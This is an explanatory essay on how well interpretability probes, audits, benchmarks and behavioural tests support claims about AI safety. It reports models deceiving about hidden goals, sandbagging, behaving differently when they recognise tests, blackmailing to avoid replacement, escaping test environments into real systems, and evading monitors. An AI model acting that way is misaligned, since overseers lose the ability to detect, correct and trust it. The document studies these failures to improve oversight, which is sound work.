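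On the same day, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, as saying that the company "claims ChatGPT is safe" while the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to commit suicide. The title of the Arizona Attorney General's Office announcement likewise describes that state's case as one about deception over ChatGPT's safety. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it had built "industry-leading" protections for different age groups. "Industry-leading" compares OpenAI with its competitors, a little like IntelliVision's claim about its accuracy, although a court might dismiss the phrase as ordinary boasting.

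These suits treat statements about safety as claims to consumers, but Bird alleges that the claim is false, not merely that OpenAI lacked evidence for it. The states can cite harmful conversations as support. Proving that a claim about a rare danger is false would be harder before the danger has occurred. A substantiation case would then have an advantage, because the FTC could ask what tests the developer had when it made the claim.

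A public interest law group sued OpenAI for an "unfair business practice" after models the company was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into parts of the AI platform Hugging Face. If that legal theory succeeds, developers could be liable for careless testing even if they never told anyone their models were safe.

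## Safety assurances based on interpretability

Tests of a chatbot's answers can reveal dangerous advice, but they can't easily rule out a hidden aim. Seth and Sankarapu point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) that a model that conceals its aim whenever someone tests it produces the same test results as a model that has none. Some researchers therefore want evidence from interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. Its most ambitious supporters hope to use it to show that a model is not deceptive and has no hidden aim. A developer could then offer that finding as an assurance, meaning a claim, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

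Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a 2025 essay that interpretability is a realistic route to reliable safeguards. The reasoning is that a capable deceptive model could tell people whatever they wanted to hear, but faking the computations behind its words would be much harder. Polygraph examiners rely on a similar idea, that people can control their words better than their sweating. The idea may work better for models than it did for people, but to find out, researchers have to establish what their methods measure, how they know the right answers, how often the methods are wrong, and whether the results hold for other models and in other laboratories.

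### How researchers look inside a model

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Every token passes through a series of layers, and each layer produces thousands of numbers called activations. Anyone with a copy of the model can read these numbers, but nobody knows in advance what they mean. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers specify the learning process but not what the model learns.

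A probe is a simple classifier that looks for one property in the activations. To build a probe for deception, researchers collect responses that they know to be honest or deceptive, record the activations, and fit a weight to each number:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Here the h's are the activations at one token and the w's are the weights. Researchers fit the weights so that deceptive responses score high and honest ones score low. For a new response, they typically average the score over its tokens and flag the response if the average exceeds a threshold. They often set the threshold at the value that only 1% of ordinary chat responses exceed.

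Individual activations are hard to interpret because a model can represent more concepts than a layer has numbers, so each number contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network meant to separate these concepts. It rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers train it to rebuild the original activations as accurately as possible while using as few features as possible. They then label a feature, for example as "refusal", based on the texts in which it is active. The label is an interpretation. The rebuilt activations also never match the originals exactly, so the dictionary may lack something that the model uses.

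Probes and sparse autoencoders find patterns that accompany a behaviour but may not cause it. Activation patching tests for causes. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) describes the method: researchers run a model on two versions of an input and copy some activations from one run into the other. Suppose a model answers a chemistry question correctly, but gets it wrong if the user first mentions wanting to hurt someone. If copying one layer's activations from the correct run into the incorrect one restores the right answer, that layer probably carries the information that made the difference.

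Some newer tools translate activations into sentences. For *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy describes a list of activations in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. A good reconstruction suggests that the description contains a lot of information. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so a fluent description can still be wrong. In practice, the descriptions were readable and became more informative as training went on.

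### Use in assessments of Claude models

Anthropic has used such evidence when assessing new models before release. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour harder to interpret. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to this recognition and reran tests, the model behaved somewhat worse in some of them. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that Anthropic's work on this problem had influenced his thinking.

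Anthropic translated Claude Opus 4.6's activations into text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that this helped them diagnose worrying behaviours and revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. They checked these findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt.

In both assessments, interpretability gave researchers leads and helped them judge how far to trust the behavioural tests, but it did not prove that there was no hidden aim. It also doesn't seem to have been decisive for outsiders. When the evaluation group METR agreed in October 2026 that the risk from misalignment in Anthropic's models was probably low, its main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited.

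### What a deception probe measures

Deception normally involves an intention to mislead, which is hard to establish even in a person. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by looking only for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model takes to be false. It accepts three kinds of evidence that a model takes a fact to be true: the fact appears clearly in the conversation, the model states it when it has no incentive to say otherwise, or the model's training succeeded only because it learned the fact.

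Researchers can test for knowing falsehoods, but models can also mislead people with true statements or by keeping quiet. Even a perfect detector of knowing falsehoods would not show that a model is free of deception in the ordinary sense. *AgentDecept* (2026), a study of AI agents under pressure, suggests that these other forms are harder to detect. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, a probe caught 56.8% of the cases in which an agent falsified something. A combined detector for falsification, concealment and equivocation caught only 35.9%.

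The same study shows how a probe can succeed without detecting a model's awareness of its own lies. The deceptive agent was Google's Gemini, but the researchers fed its transcripts to another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probe to GLM's activations. The probe probably detected GLM's representation of a transcript that described deceptive behaviour, and it can't have detected anything inside Gemini.

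Studies of graphology solved a similar problem by giving the same scripts to people who knew nothing about handwriting. The equivalent control for a probe is a monitor that reads only the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues included one when they tested probes on agents secretly instructed to carry out a harmful side task. They used the accuracy index that the National Research Council used for polygraphs, known in machine learning as AUROC. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their best probe scored 0.987 and the best text monitor 0.977.

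The gap was wider when the threshold was strict enough to limit the false positive rate to 1%. The best probe on the largest Qwen model then flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a text monitor did. But the text monitors did not have access to the agents' written reasoning, and some leading commercial models performed poorly as monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests. The probes' advantage might be smaller for developers with unrestricted access to such models.

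A stronger test compares two models that give the same answer, where only one is lying. The researchers took two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, though only one of them had it. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. The lies could not be distinguished from the honest denials by their text, so the probe must have used information from inside the models.

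However, a probe may not be needed to get that information. The researchers also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully, and compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying a lie. Across eight models with hidden goals, this simple method had a median score of 0.913 on the accuracy index, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

### Knowing when a model is lying

Researchers have no collection of highly capable models that developed hidden aims on their own and lied about them, so they study "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) explains why the ground truth is often still uncertain, even though the researchers chose the flaw.

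If researchers train a model to say that the sky is green, the model is lying only if it still represents the sky as some other colour. It might instead have come to accept the false claim, or learned to produce the words automatically. Researchers testing a lie-detection probe on the model would then mark the probe wrong for correctly finding no sign of lying. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute reviewed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

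The researchers then trained 13 new models with seven kinds of hidden behaviour. One kind treats every user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender, even though its written reasoning shows that it assumes the user is a woman. The researchers also checked whether this assumption affected tasks outside the training data. For example, when asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, the model used feminine word endings. In such tests, the gender models behaved as intended 78% of the time when built on the newer of two base models and 60% when built on the older one.

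These checks make the labels more trustworthy but also bias the sample. Researchers can include a lie only if they can detect it some other way, so the hardest lies to detect never enter the study. Field studies of the polygraph have the same problem when they rely on confessions. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this bias favoured one of their own detectors, a language model that read the written reasoning. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on lies and honest answers, was 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning.

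### Error rates

In an influential 2025 study, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, trained a linear probe on simple factual statements paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive. They then tested it on more realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading. Seth and Sankarapu report that the accuracy index ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 and the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%.

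The 1% false positive rate applies to ordinary chat, most of which has nothing to do with deception. An honest answer to an awkward question about share dealing might resemble a lie more than an honest recipe does. If so, the rate would be higher in the conversations where a monitor matters most.

When Cooney and colleagues repeated the study, they found that its code set the threshold incorrectly. The code pooled token scores from all the ordinary responses instead of first averaging them within each response. The resulting threshold must have been too low and flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses. With the correct threshold, the share of lies the probe caught fell from at least 96% to 73.2%, which is still far better than chance.

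Even with the original figures, most flags would be false when deception is rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive responses and has a false positive rate of 1%. If a developer uses it to monitor one million responses, of which 100 are deceptive, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 9,999 (1% of the other 999,900). Its positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, is 95/10,094, or about 0.9%.

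To make half of the flags genuine without missing more lies, the developer would have to lower the false positive rate to about 1 in 10,500. To show a rate this low by the 3/n rule, the developer would need about 32,000 honest responses with no false flags, and those responses would have to resemble the ones the probe is used on in practice.

A probe can miss many more lies when its threshold is made stricter. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* had an index of 0.979, far above the median of 0.86 for laboratory studies of the polygraph. But when the researchers tightened its threshold to flag 1% of neutral turns instead of 2%, the share of deceptive cases it caught fell from 56.8% to 18.9%. A developer who reports only the index leaves out the share of lies the probe catches at a given threshold, which is what its users most need to know.

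A second check with the same error rates would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first's. Of the original million responses, about 90 real lies and 100 false alarms would remain flagged, few enough for people to review easily. But two checks may fail on the same cases, as the FBI's fingerprint examiners did with Brandon Mayfield. A second probe trained on similar data would probably add less than a person or model that examined the evidence in a different way.

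### From specially trained models to ordinary ones

Cooney and colleagues tested detectors both on models that they had instructed to lie and on their 13 model organisms. Two of the detectors were probes, one following Apollo's method and the other trained on a model's answers to the question "did you lie?" The third used the model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions. The table gives their median balanced accuracy, on which 0.5 is chance:

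| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The researchers distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weaker is that they add something useful to a wider investigation, and the stronger is that they can support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability". Such a claim could provide much of the support for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors were far from being able to support claims of this kind.

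A clean result from such a detector would be weak evidence that a model is honest. If the "did you lie?" probe keeps its intended false positive rate of 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.65 implies that it catches about 31% of lies. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, asks the model about it, and gets a denial that the probe does not flag. That estimate should fall only to about 7%. If the probe caught 95% of lies, it should fall to about 0.6%. The value of the assurance therefore depends mostly on how well the probe detects lies in that particular kind of model, which is very hard to measure.

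Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on some of the same models. They trained more elaborate probes, which combined information from several layers and many tokens, on 163,016 transcripts, only a small part of which came from the models they were testing. They tested the probes on seven of the earlier model organisms and an eighth that they trained. The accuracy index was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on a model that deliberately did badly in mathematics.

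The researchers argue that the mathematics model may not have been aware of its hidden goal when they asked about it. When they put an example of the behaviour into the conversation, the index rose to 0.93. The explanation is plausible, and they tested it in several ways, but it also shows how difficult the failures are to interpret, since a probe's developer could excuse almost any missed lie by saying that the model didn't know it was lying.

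The researchers trained the eighth model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With non-paying users it behaved normally. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers, but flagged only 2% of its denials to non-paying users. The researchers suggest that the model took on a different persona with non-paying users, one that did not "believe" it had the goal. An auditor who posed as a non-paying user could therefore have missed that the model was misleading business customers.

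The best evidence about ordinary models comes from political questions. Some Chinese models give false answers on subjects that are sensitive in China. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested six models on 90 such questions, and the probes scored at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. This is encouraging because the falsehoods came from the models' original developers, not from special training by the researchers. But the researchers used only answers that another AI model had judged almost certainly false or almost entirely truthful. Half-truths would probably be harder to classify, and repeating an official position may have little in common with having a secret plan.

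Independent replication has been useful but rare. Replication of the 2025 study produced a smaller headline result, and no other group appears to have repeated the newer study by early December 2026. PCAST wanted at least two suitable studies of a forensic method before accepting it as valid. Hollinsworth and colleagues have released their data and probes, so others can check the results on publicly available models. Checking a company's claims about its own unreleased model is harder because, as Seth and Sankarapu point out, independent evaluators normally lack the access to a model's internals that these methods require.

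### Audits for hidden aims

A probe tests for a property that someone has already chosen, so an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model needs tools that can suggest possibilities. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting known biases in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders.

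The game showed that auditors can find a hidden objective that a model will not disclose. It is unclear how much interpretability contributed, because the three successful teams had the model's training data as well as its internals, while the fourth had neither. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found that AI agents could succeed on a similar task without the training data if they had translations of the model's activations.

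Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, compared tools more systematically. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding, succeeding if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. All three used another model to write a wide variety of prompts, and none looked inside the model being investigated.

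Tools that look inside the model raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confession. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations. Nobody knows which group a model that acquired an aim naturally would resemble, so an auditor can't tell which success rate to expect.

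Every model in the test had a hidden behaviour, and the investigator's task was to identify it. The design resembles the closed-set studies of firearms examiners, in which the right gun was always among those tested. It measures how often investigators find a hidden behaviour that exists, but not how often they would report one in a model that had none. Such false positives could be common, because investigators were allowed ten guesses.

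Sparse autoencoders did particularly badly in these comparisons. Sheshadri and colleagues found that they gave little benefit on any type of model. Seth and Sankarapu cite other studies in which the autoencoders did worse than linear probes on practical tasks, and one in which they failed to beat a random baseline. Simpler tools may be enough for some purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons, the model's basic units, to detect harmful text. Neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they needed no training and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

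### Where the polygraph comparison fails

Unlike a polygraph examiner, whose one suspect remembers the first test when the second begins, researchers can copy a model, ask each copy the same question in different circumstances, and delete the conversation afterwards. Hollinsworth and colleagues used this to find out what models believed. They asked a model the same exam question ten times without any pressure and kept the question only if all ten answers agreed. They then gave the model a hint that pointed to another answer. If the model changed its answer, they had good reason to think it was saying something it took to be false.

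Researchers can also test an explanation by altering the model. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would produce. They traced the drop to a feature associated with refusal, and suppressing that one feature raised accuracy to 93%. Anthropic describes the work as preliminary, but it is much stronger evidence of a cause than any correlation between lying and sweating.

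Experiments like this let interpretability researchers investigate construct validity, which polygraph research largely neglected. They can also test a method on thousands of cases at low cost, so they have less excuse for poor evidence than polygraph researchers did.

But an experiment on one behaviour can't show that a model has no other harmful behaviours. Changing the activations may also put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Sengupta and colleagues add that several explanations may fit the same behaviour, and warn of "explanation theater", persuasive accounts of a model's workings that fail under scrutiny. A capable model might also learn to defeat such measures, but Cooney and colleagues did not test this.

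### Nanda's reply and the laboratories' new priorities

Nanda had once agreed that interpretability was the way to reliable safeguards. In a personal reply to Amodei's essay, he wrote that supporters of this view saw the flaws of behavioural tests clearly but expected too much of interpretability. Researchers don't know what really happens inside a model, so they can't measure how much of it they have understood, and their tools miss things. Above all, he doubted that they could prove that something was absent from a model. They might find signs of deception, but if they found none, they could not be sure that they had looked everywhere. He did not know whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough.

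Nanda did not want researchers to give up on interpretability. A probe that takes little compute could screen all of a model's responses and pass the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate check. Even a probe no more accurate than other methods would be useful if it made different mistakes. He acknowledged that Amodei had not explicitly called interpretability the only reliable route, and that AI systems might make breakthroughs in the field that he could not foresee.

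The results from 2026 mostly support Nanda. The newer probes are much better than he could have assumed, which strengthens the case for using them as monitors. They cannot prove a negative, because the Bird Labs model could pass an audit simply if it were tested with the wrong kind of user. But Amodei's argument still has some force, since behavioural tests cannot prove a negative either, and the probes did distinguish between identical denials.

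The leading laboratories have since changed their research priorities. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to working directly on practical safety problems and measuring its progress with experiments.

Anthropic announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the company's interpretability team had mainly aimed to explain fully how neural networks work by breaking them into understandable parts. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning and finding the causes of incidents.

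One of Lindsey's reasons is that the alternatives are becoming more difficult. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If people can learn less from what models write, they have a greater need for methods that examine the models' internals. This is a good reason to research those methods, but it isn't evidence that they work.

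## Capability and safety claims based on testing models

Developers still base most safety claims on a model's behaviour because researchers can't yet show from its internals that it has no hidden aim. Testers give the model tasks or send it dangerous requests, and record what it does. They may claim that the model can do something, that it cannot, or that it will not, and these claims need very different amounts of evidence.

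### Can, cannot and will not

If a model breaks into a realistic test network once without help, it can break into a company's computer network, no matter how many times it failed before. The only serious doubt is whether the test had a fault, such as a password left in plain view.

If the model never breaks into the target system, the result shows only that these testers could not get it to do so. The model may lack the skill, or it may not have used its full ability. The testers may also have written poor instructions, stopped too early or withheld a tool that a real attacker would have.

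*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024) shows how much the testers' effort matters. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to do badly at a task unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. Further training on a few good examples was often enough. A tester who only asked questions would have concluded that these models lacked an ability they had. The models had not learned to resist retraining, and abilities might be harder to recover from a model that had.

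A claim that a model will not do something also depends on how many times it was tested and under what conditions. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. This shows that the model would do so under those conditions. A tester who stopped after five runs would have had about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong at that rate. The rate could be much lower for the public version, which has its safeguards on.

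Claims that a model lacks a capability become harder to support as models improve. Anthropic assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company's best task-based tests for this had saturated by August 2026. Once models score near the maximum, developers can't cite failure on the test as reassurance.

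The evaluation group METR examined the question with access to extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily check this judgment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers.

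### What benchmarks measure

Developers usually report abilities as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A benchmark needs construct validity as much as a personality test does. If a developer says that a score measures reasoning, someone has to show that a model can't score well without reasoning.

For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half of the benchmarks aimed to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear and agreed definition. About 27% relied on convenience samples, meaning tasks chosen because they were easy to obtain, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

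Convenient tasks can mislead subtly. Mathematics exams for students without calculators use numbers that are easy to work with. A model that does well on such an exam may still make mistakes with the awkward numbers common in real calculations. The lack of statistics matters most when models have similar scores. On a benchmark of 200 questions, the gap between 80% and 83% is six questions, which could easily be luck.

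The review found weaknesses in how researchers design benchmarks and report results. A vaguely defined benchmark may still rank models in a useful order, but the word "harmlessness" in its title is not evidence that it measures harmlessness.

Safety benchmarks typically count how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested how much that count depends on trivial details. They took 160 requests from an established benchmark, wrote each in 20 versions that differed only in details such as capitalization and the wording of the instructions, and gave them all to 11 models. The gap in safety score between the best and worst versions was at least five percentage points for most models and about 20 for one.

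Five points is eight requests out of 160, and chance may account for some of that. Twenty points, or 32 requests, is harder to attribute to chance. All the models were fairly small, and larger ones may be steadier. Developers can reduce the problem with little effort by testing many versions and reporting the worst score, although a determined user can try far more than 20 versions.

The researchers contrast these benchmarks with crash tests. A car that protects its passengers at 100 km/h should also protect them at 60, because engineers understand how speed affects a crash. Nobody has a comparable theory of which features of a request make a model answer it, so a refusal in one wording doesn't guarantee a refusal in another. That is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a guarantee. Stanovsky and colleagues also say that safety scores don't indicate how models perform in real use,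 but their experiment can't show this because it didn't measure real use.

### SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create. The original SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software. The model receives a description of a fault and the program's code, and writes a change. Automatic tests, which the model doesn't see, then check whether the change works. Some of the problems were unfair or impossible, so in 2024 OpenAI paid software developers to screen them and published 500 of those that passed under the name SWE-bench Verified. For more than a year, the leading AI developers quoted their scores on it when they released a model.

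By early 2026 the best scores had levelled off at about 81%. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that one of its older models, o3, had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. On some problems, a model could fix the fault and still fail because the automatic tests required a particular way of writing the fix, such as using a function name that the description never mentioned, or checked for features that nobody had asked for.

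OpenAI audited only problems that a model had struggled with, where flaws were most likely, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems it found make up about 82 of the 500, or 16%. If a correct solution failed on all of those, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. Most of the gap between the best models and a perfect score therefore reflected faults in the benchmark.

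The audit also found that leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce from memory some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. The problems and their solutions had been public for years and were evidently in the models' training data. A model that reproduces a memorized fix gets credit for a skill it may not have, so the same benchmark could overstate one model's ability while understating another's.

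OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. It deserves some credit for publishing evidence against its own measure, but paid experts had missed the flaws in an earlier screening, and they were found only after models had solved nearly all the other problems. Such flaws might go unnoticed for longer in a safety benchmark, because developers have much less reason to look for faults in a test their models pass than in one they fail.

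*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a similar worry about tests of alignment, meaning whether a model has the aims its developer intended. Companies report scores on these tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the models behave better or only taught them to do well on the tests.

### A test with no failures

Suppose a developer sends a chatbot 10,000 requests for dangerous instructions and the chatbot refuses them all. The 3/n rule, which also applies to firearms examiners with a perfect record, puts the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate at 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%.

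Whether that is low enough depends partly on how many people use the chatbot. ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025). If one message in 10,000 asked for dangerous instructions of the kind tested, the chatbot would receive 1.8 million such requests a week. A failure rate of 0.03% would produce 540 dangerous answers a week. The true number could be zero, but the test can't rule out 540. To bring the upper limit down to one a week, the developer would need 5.4 million refusals in testing without a failure.

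A few hundred answers about picking locks might be tolerable, but even one good answer about making a pathogen might not be. For harm that severe, no practical number of tests would be enough by itself. The developer would need other evidence, such as proof that the model lacks the information needed to answer or that a separate filter would block the answer.

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Staff may send each of their 10,000 test requests once, while a real user may spend an hour rephrasing one. If the 10,000 consist of 500 requests in 20 versions each, the tests also aren't independent, and the true limit is higher than 0.03%.

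Only tests in which the model had a chance to misbehave should count towards n. Anthropic's search for security incidents in its own records is a good example. In July 2026 the company reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. It had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set containing a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

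The four incidents in 481 million transcripts all occurred in tests built by one partner, where the model was told it was in a simulation but was connected to the real internet by mistake. The overall rate is about one in 120 million, but most of the transcripts probably came from tests without that fault. The relevant rate is the share of tests with the fault that led to an incident, which must be far higher.

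The search may also have missed incidents. It found all four known ones, but a search that misses 53% of incidents would still find four out of four about 5% of the time, so the calculation behind the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 53% on the share missed. This limit holds only if unknown incidents are no harder to find than known ones.

### When a model recognises a test

More tests would eventually expose a model that misbehaves at random, but they might never expose one that behaves well only when it is being tested. Seth and Sankarapu therefore argue that test results can't rule out a hidden aim.

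Bayes' theorem makes the argument more precise. Suppose an auditor is considering whether a model has a hidden aim, and the model passes every test. Then:

odds after testing = odds before × (chance of passing with the aim / chance of passing without it)

If the auditor starts with a 10% chance that the aim exists, the odds are 1 to 9. A model that always hides the aim successfully is as likely to pass as a model without it, so the fraction is 1 and the chance stays at 10%, however many tests the auditor runs. If a model with the aim would reveal it in half of all audits, the fraction is about one half, and passing an audit lowers the chance to about 5%.

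The conclusion therefore depends on how well models can hide things, and Seth and Sankarapu's argument is strongest for a model that never gives itself away. Such a model would need considerable skill to recognise every test, work out what the testers were looking for and avoid mistakes over thousands of conversations. Tests of weaker models can still be informative, because a weak model with a hidden aim would probably reveal it.

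By 2025, models could partly tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from each, and asked which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92 on the accuracy index used for polygraphs and probes, where 0.5 is chance. Much better models have appeared since then.

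Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave models an invented job at a company that planned to replace them, along with compromising information about the executive responsible. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and 6.5% of those where it wrote that it thought it was being tested. This doesn't prove that recognising the test changed the model's behaviour, since the runs may have differed in other ways, and a model might write that a scenario is fake to excuse what it was going to do anyway. The later experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests is better evidence that recognition affects behaviour.

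Testers can try to make their tests more realistic, for instance by building them from records of real use. But a model may also learn to recognise the improved tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4.6 that testers can't assume a model hasn't recognised a test just because it doesn't mention being tested.

### Written reasoning as a check

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other models to check that reasoning for signs of trouble. This gives testers evidence beyond the final behaviour. If a model writes out a plan to behave well only until the test is over, its record will differ from an honest model's even if both behave the same way during the test.

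The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that this check is becoming less dependable. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor weakened faster than the institute had expected. The institute's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), published in May, had described how such a decline was likely to happen, drawing partly on 25 expert interviews.

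It also told models to escape weak simulated enclosures while a monitor watched only their actions, and recent models evaded the monitor more often than earlier ones. The models were following instructions, so the test shows what they can do but gives little evidence about what they would choose to do. The result still weakens any safety argument that relies on models being unable to act unnoticed. The institute thinks other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

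OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments on training. OpenAI measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what they write. Models got better at reasoning without writing when they had better basic training and some design changes, and later training could increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls both imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent.

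### METR's review of a low-risk claim

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. The company had rated this risk "very low" in its previous report. The claim mainly concerned Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called "Model 2" in the report.

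Anthropic says that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. It also says that a severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely, which is a claim about what the models will do rather than what they can do. If that claim is wrong, Anthropic says, its safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm.

Anthropic gives four reasons for considering severe hidden misalignment very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained these particular models, and its tests of their alignment. It says each reason shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four can make a strong case if they are independent, but Anthropic presumably judged its earlier models by similar tests. If models tend to recognise tests, both its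 past experience and its current assessment could be unreliable for the same reason, just as one unusually similar fingerprint misled several FBI examiners.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers state that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and that their review was relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the evidence in the report supported its conclusion, but not whether Anthropic had left out anything important. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, though it redacted nothing.

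METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the company's safeguards or alignment training. This is sensible, because a model that can't carry out a complicated plan unnoticed is fairly safe whatever its aims. But it will hold only until models become more capable, and they are improving quickly.

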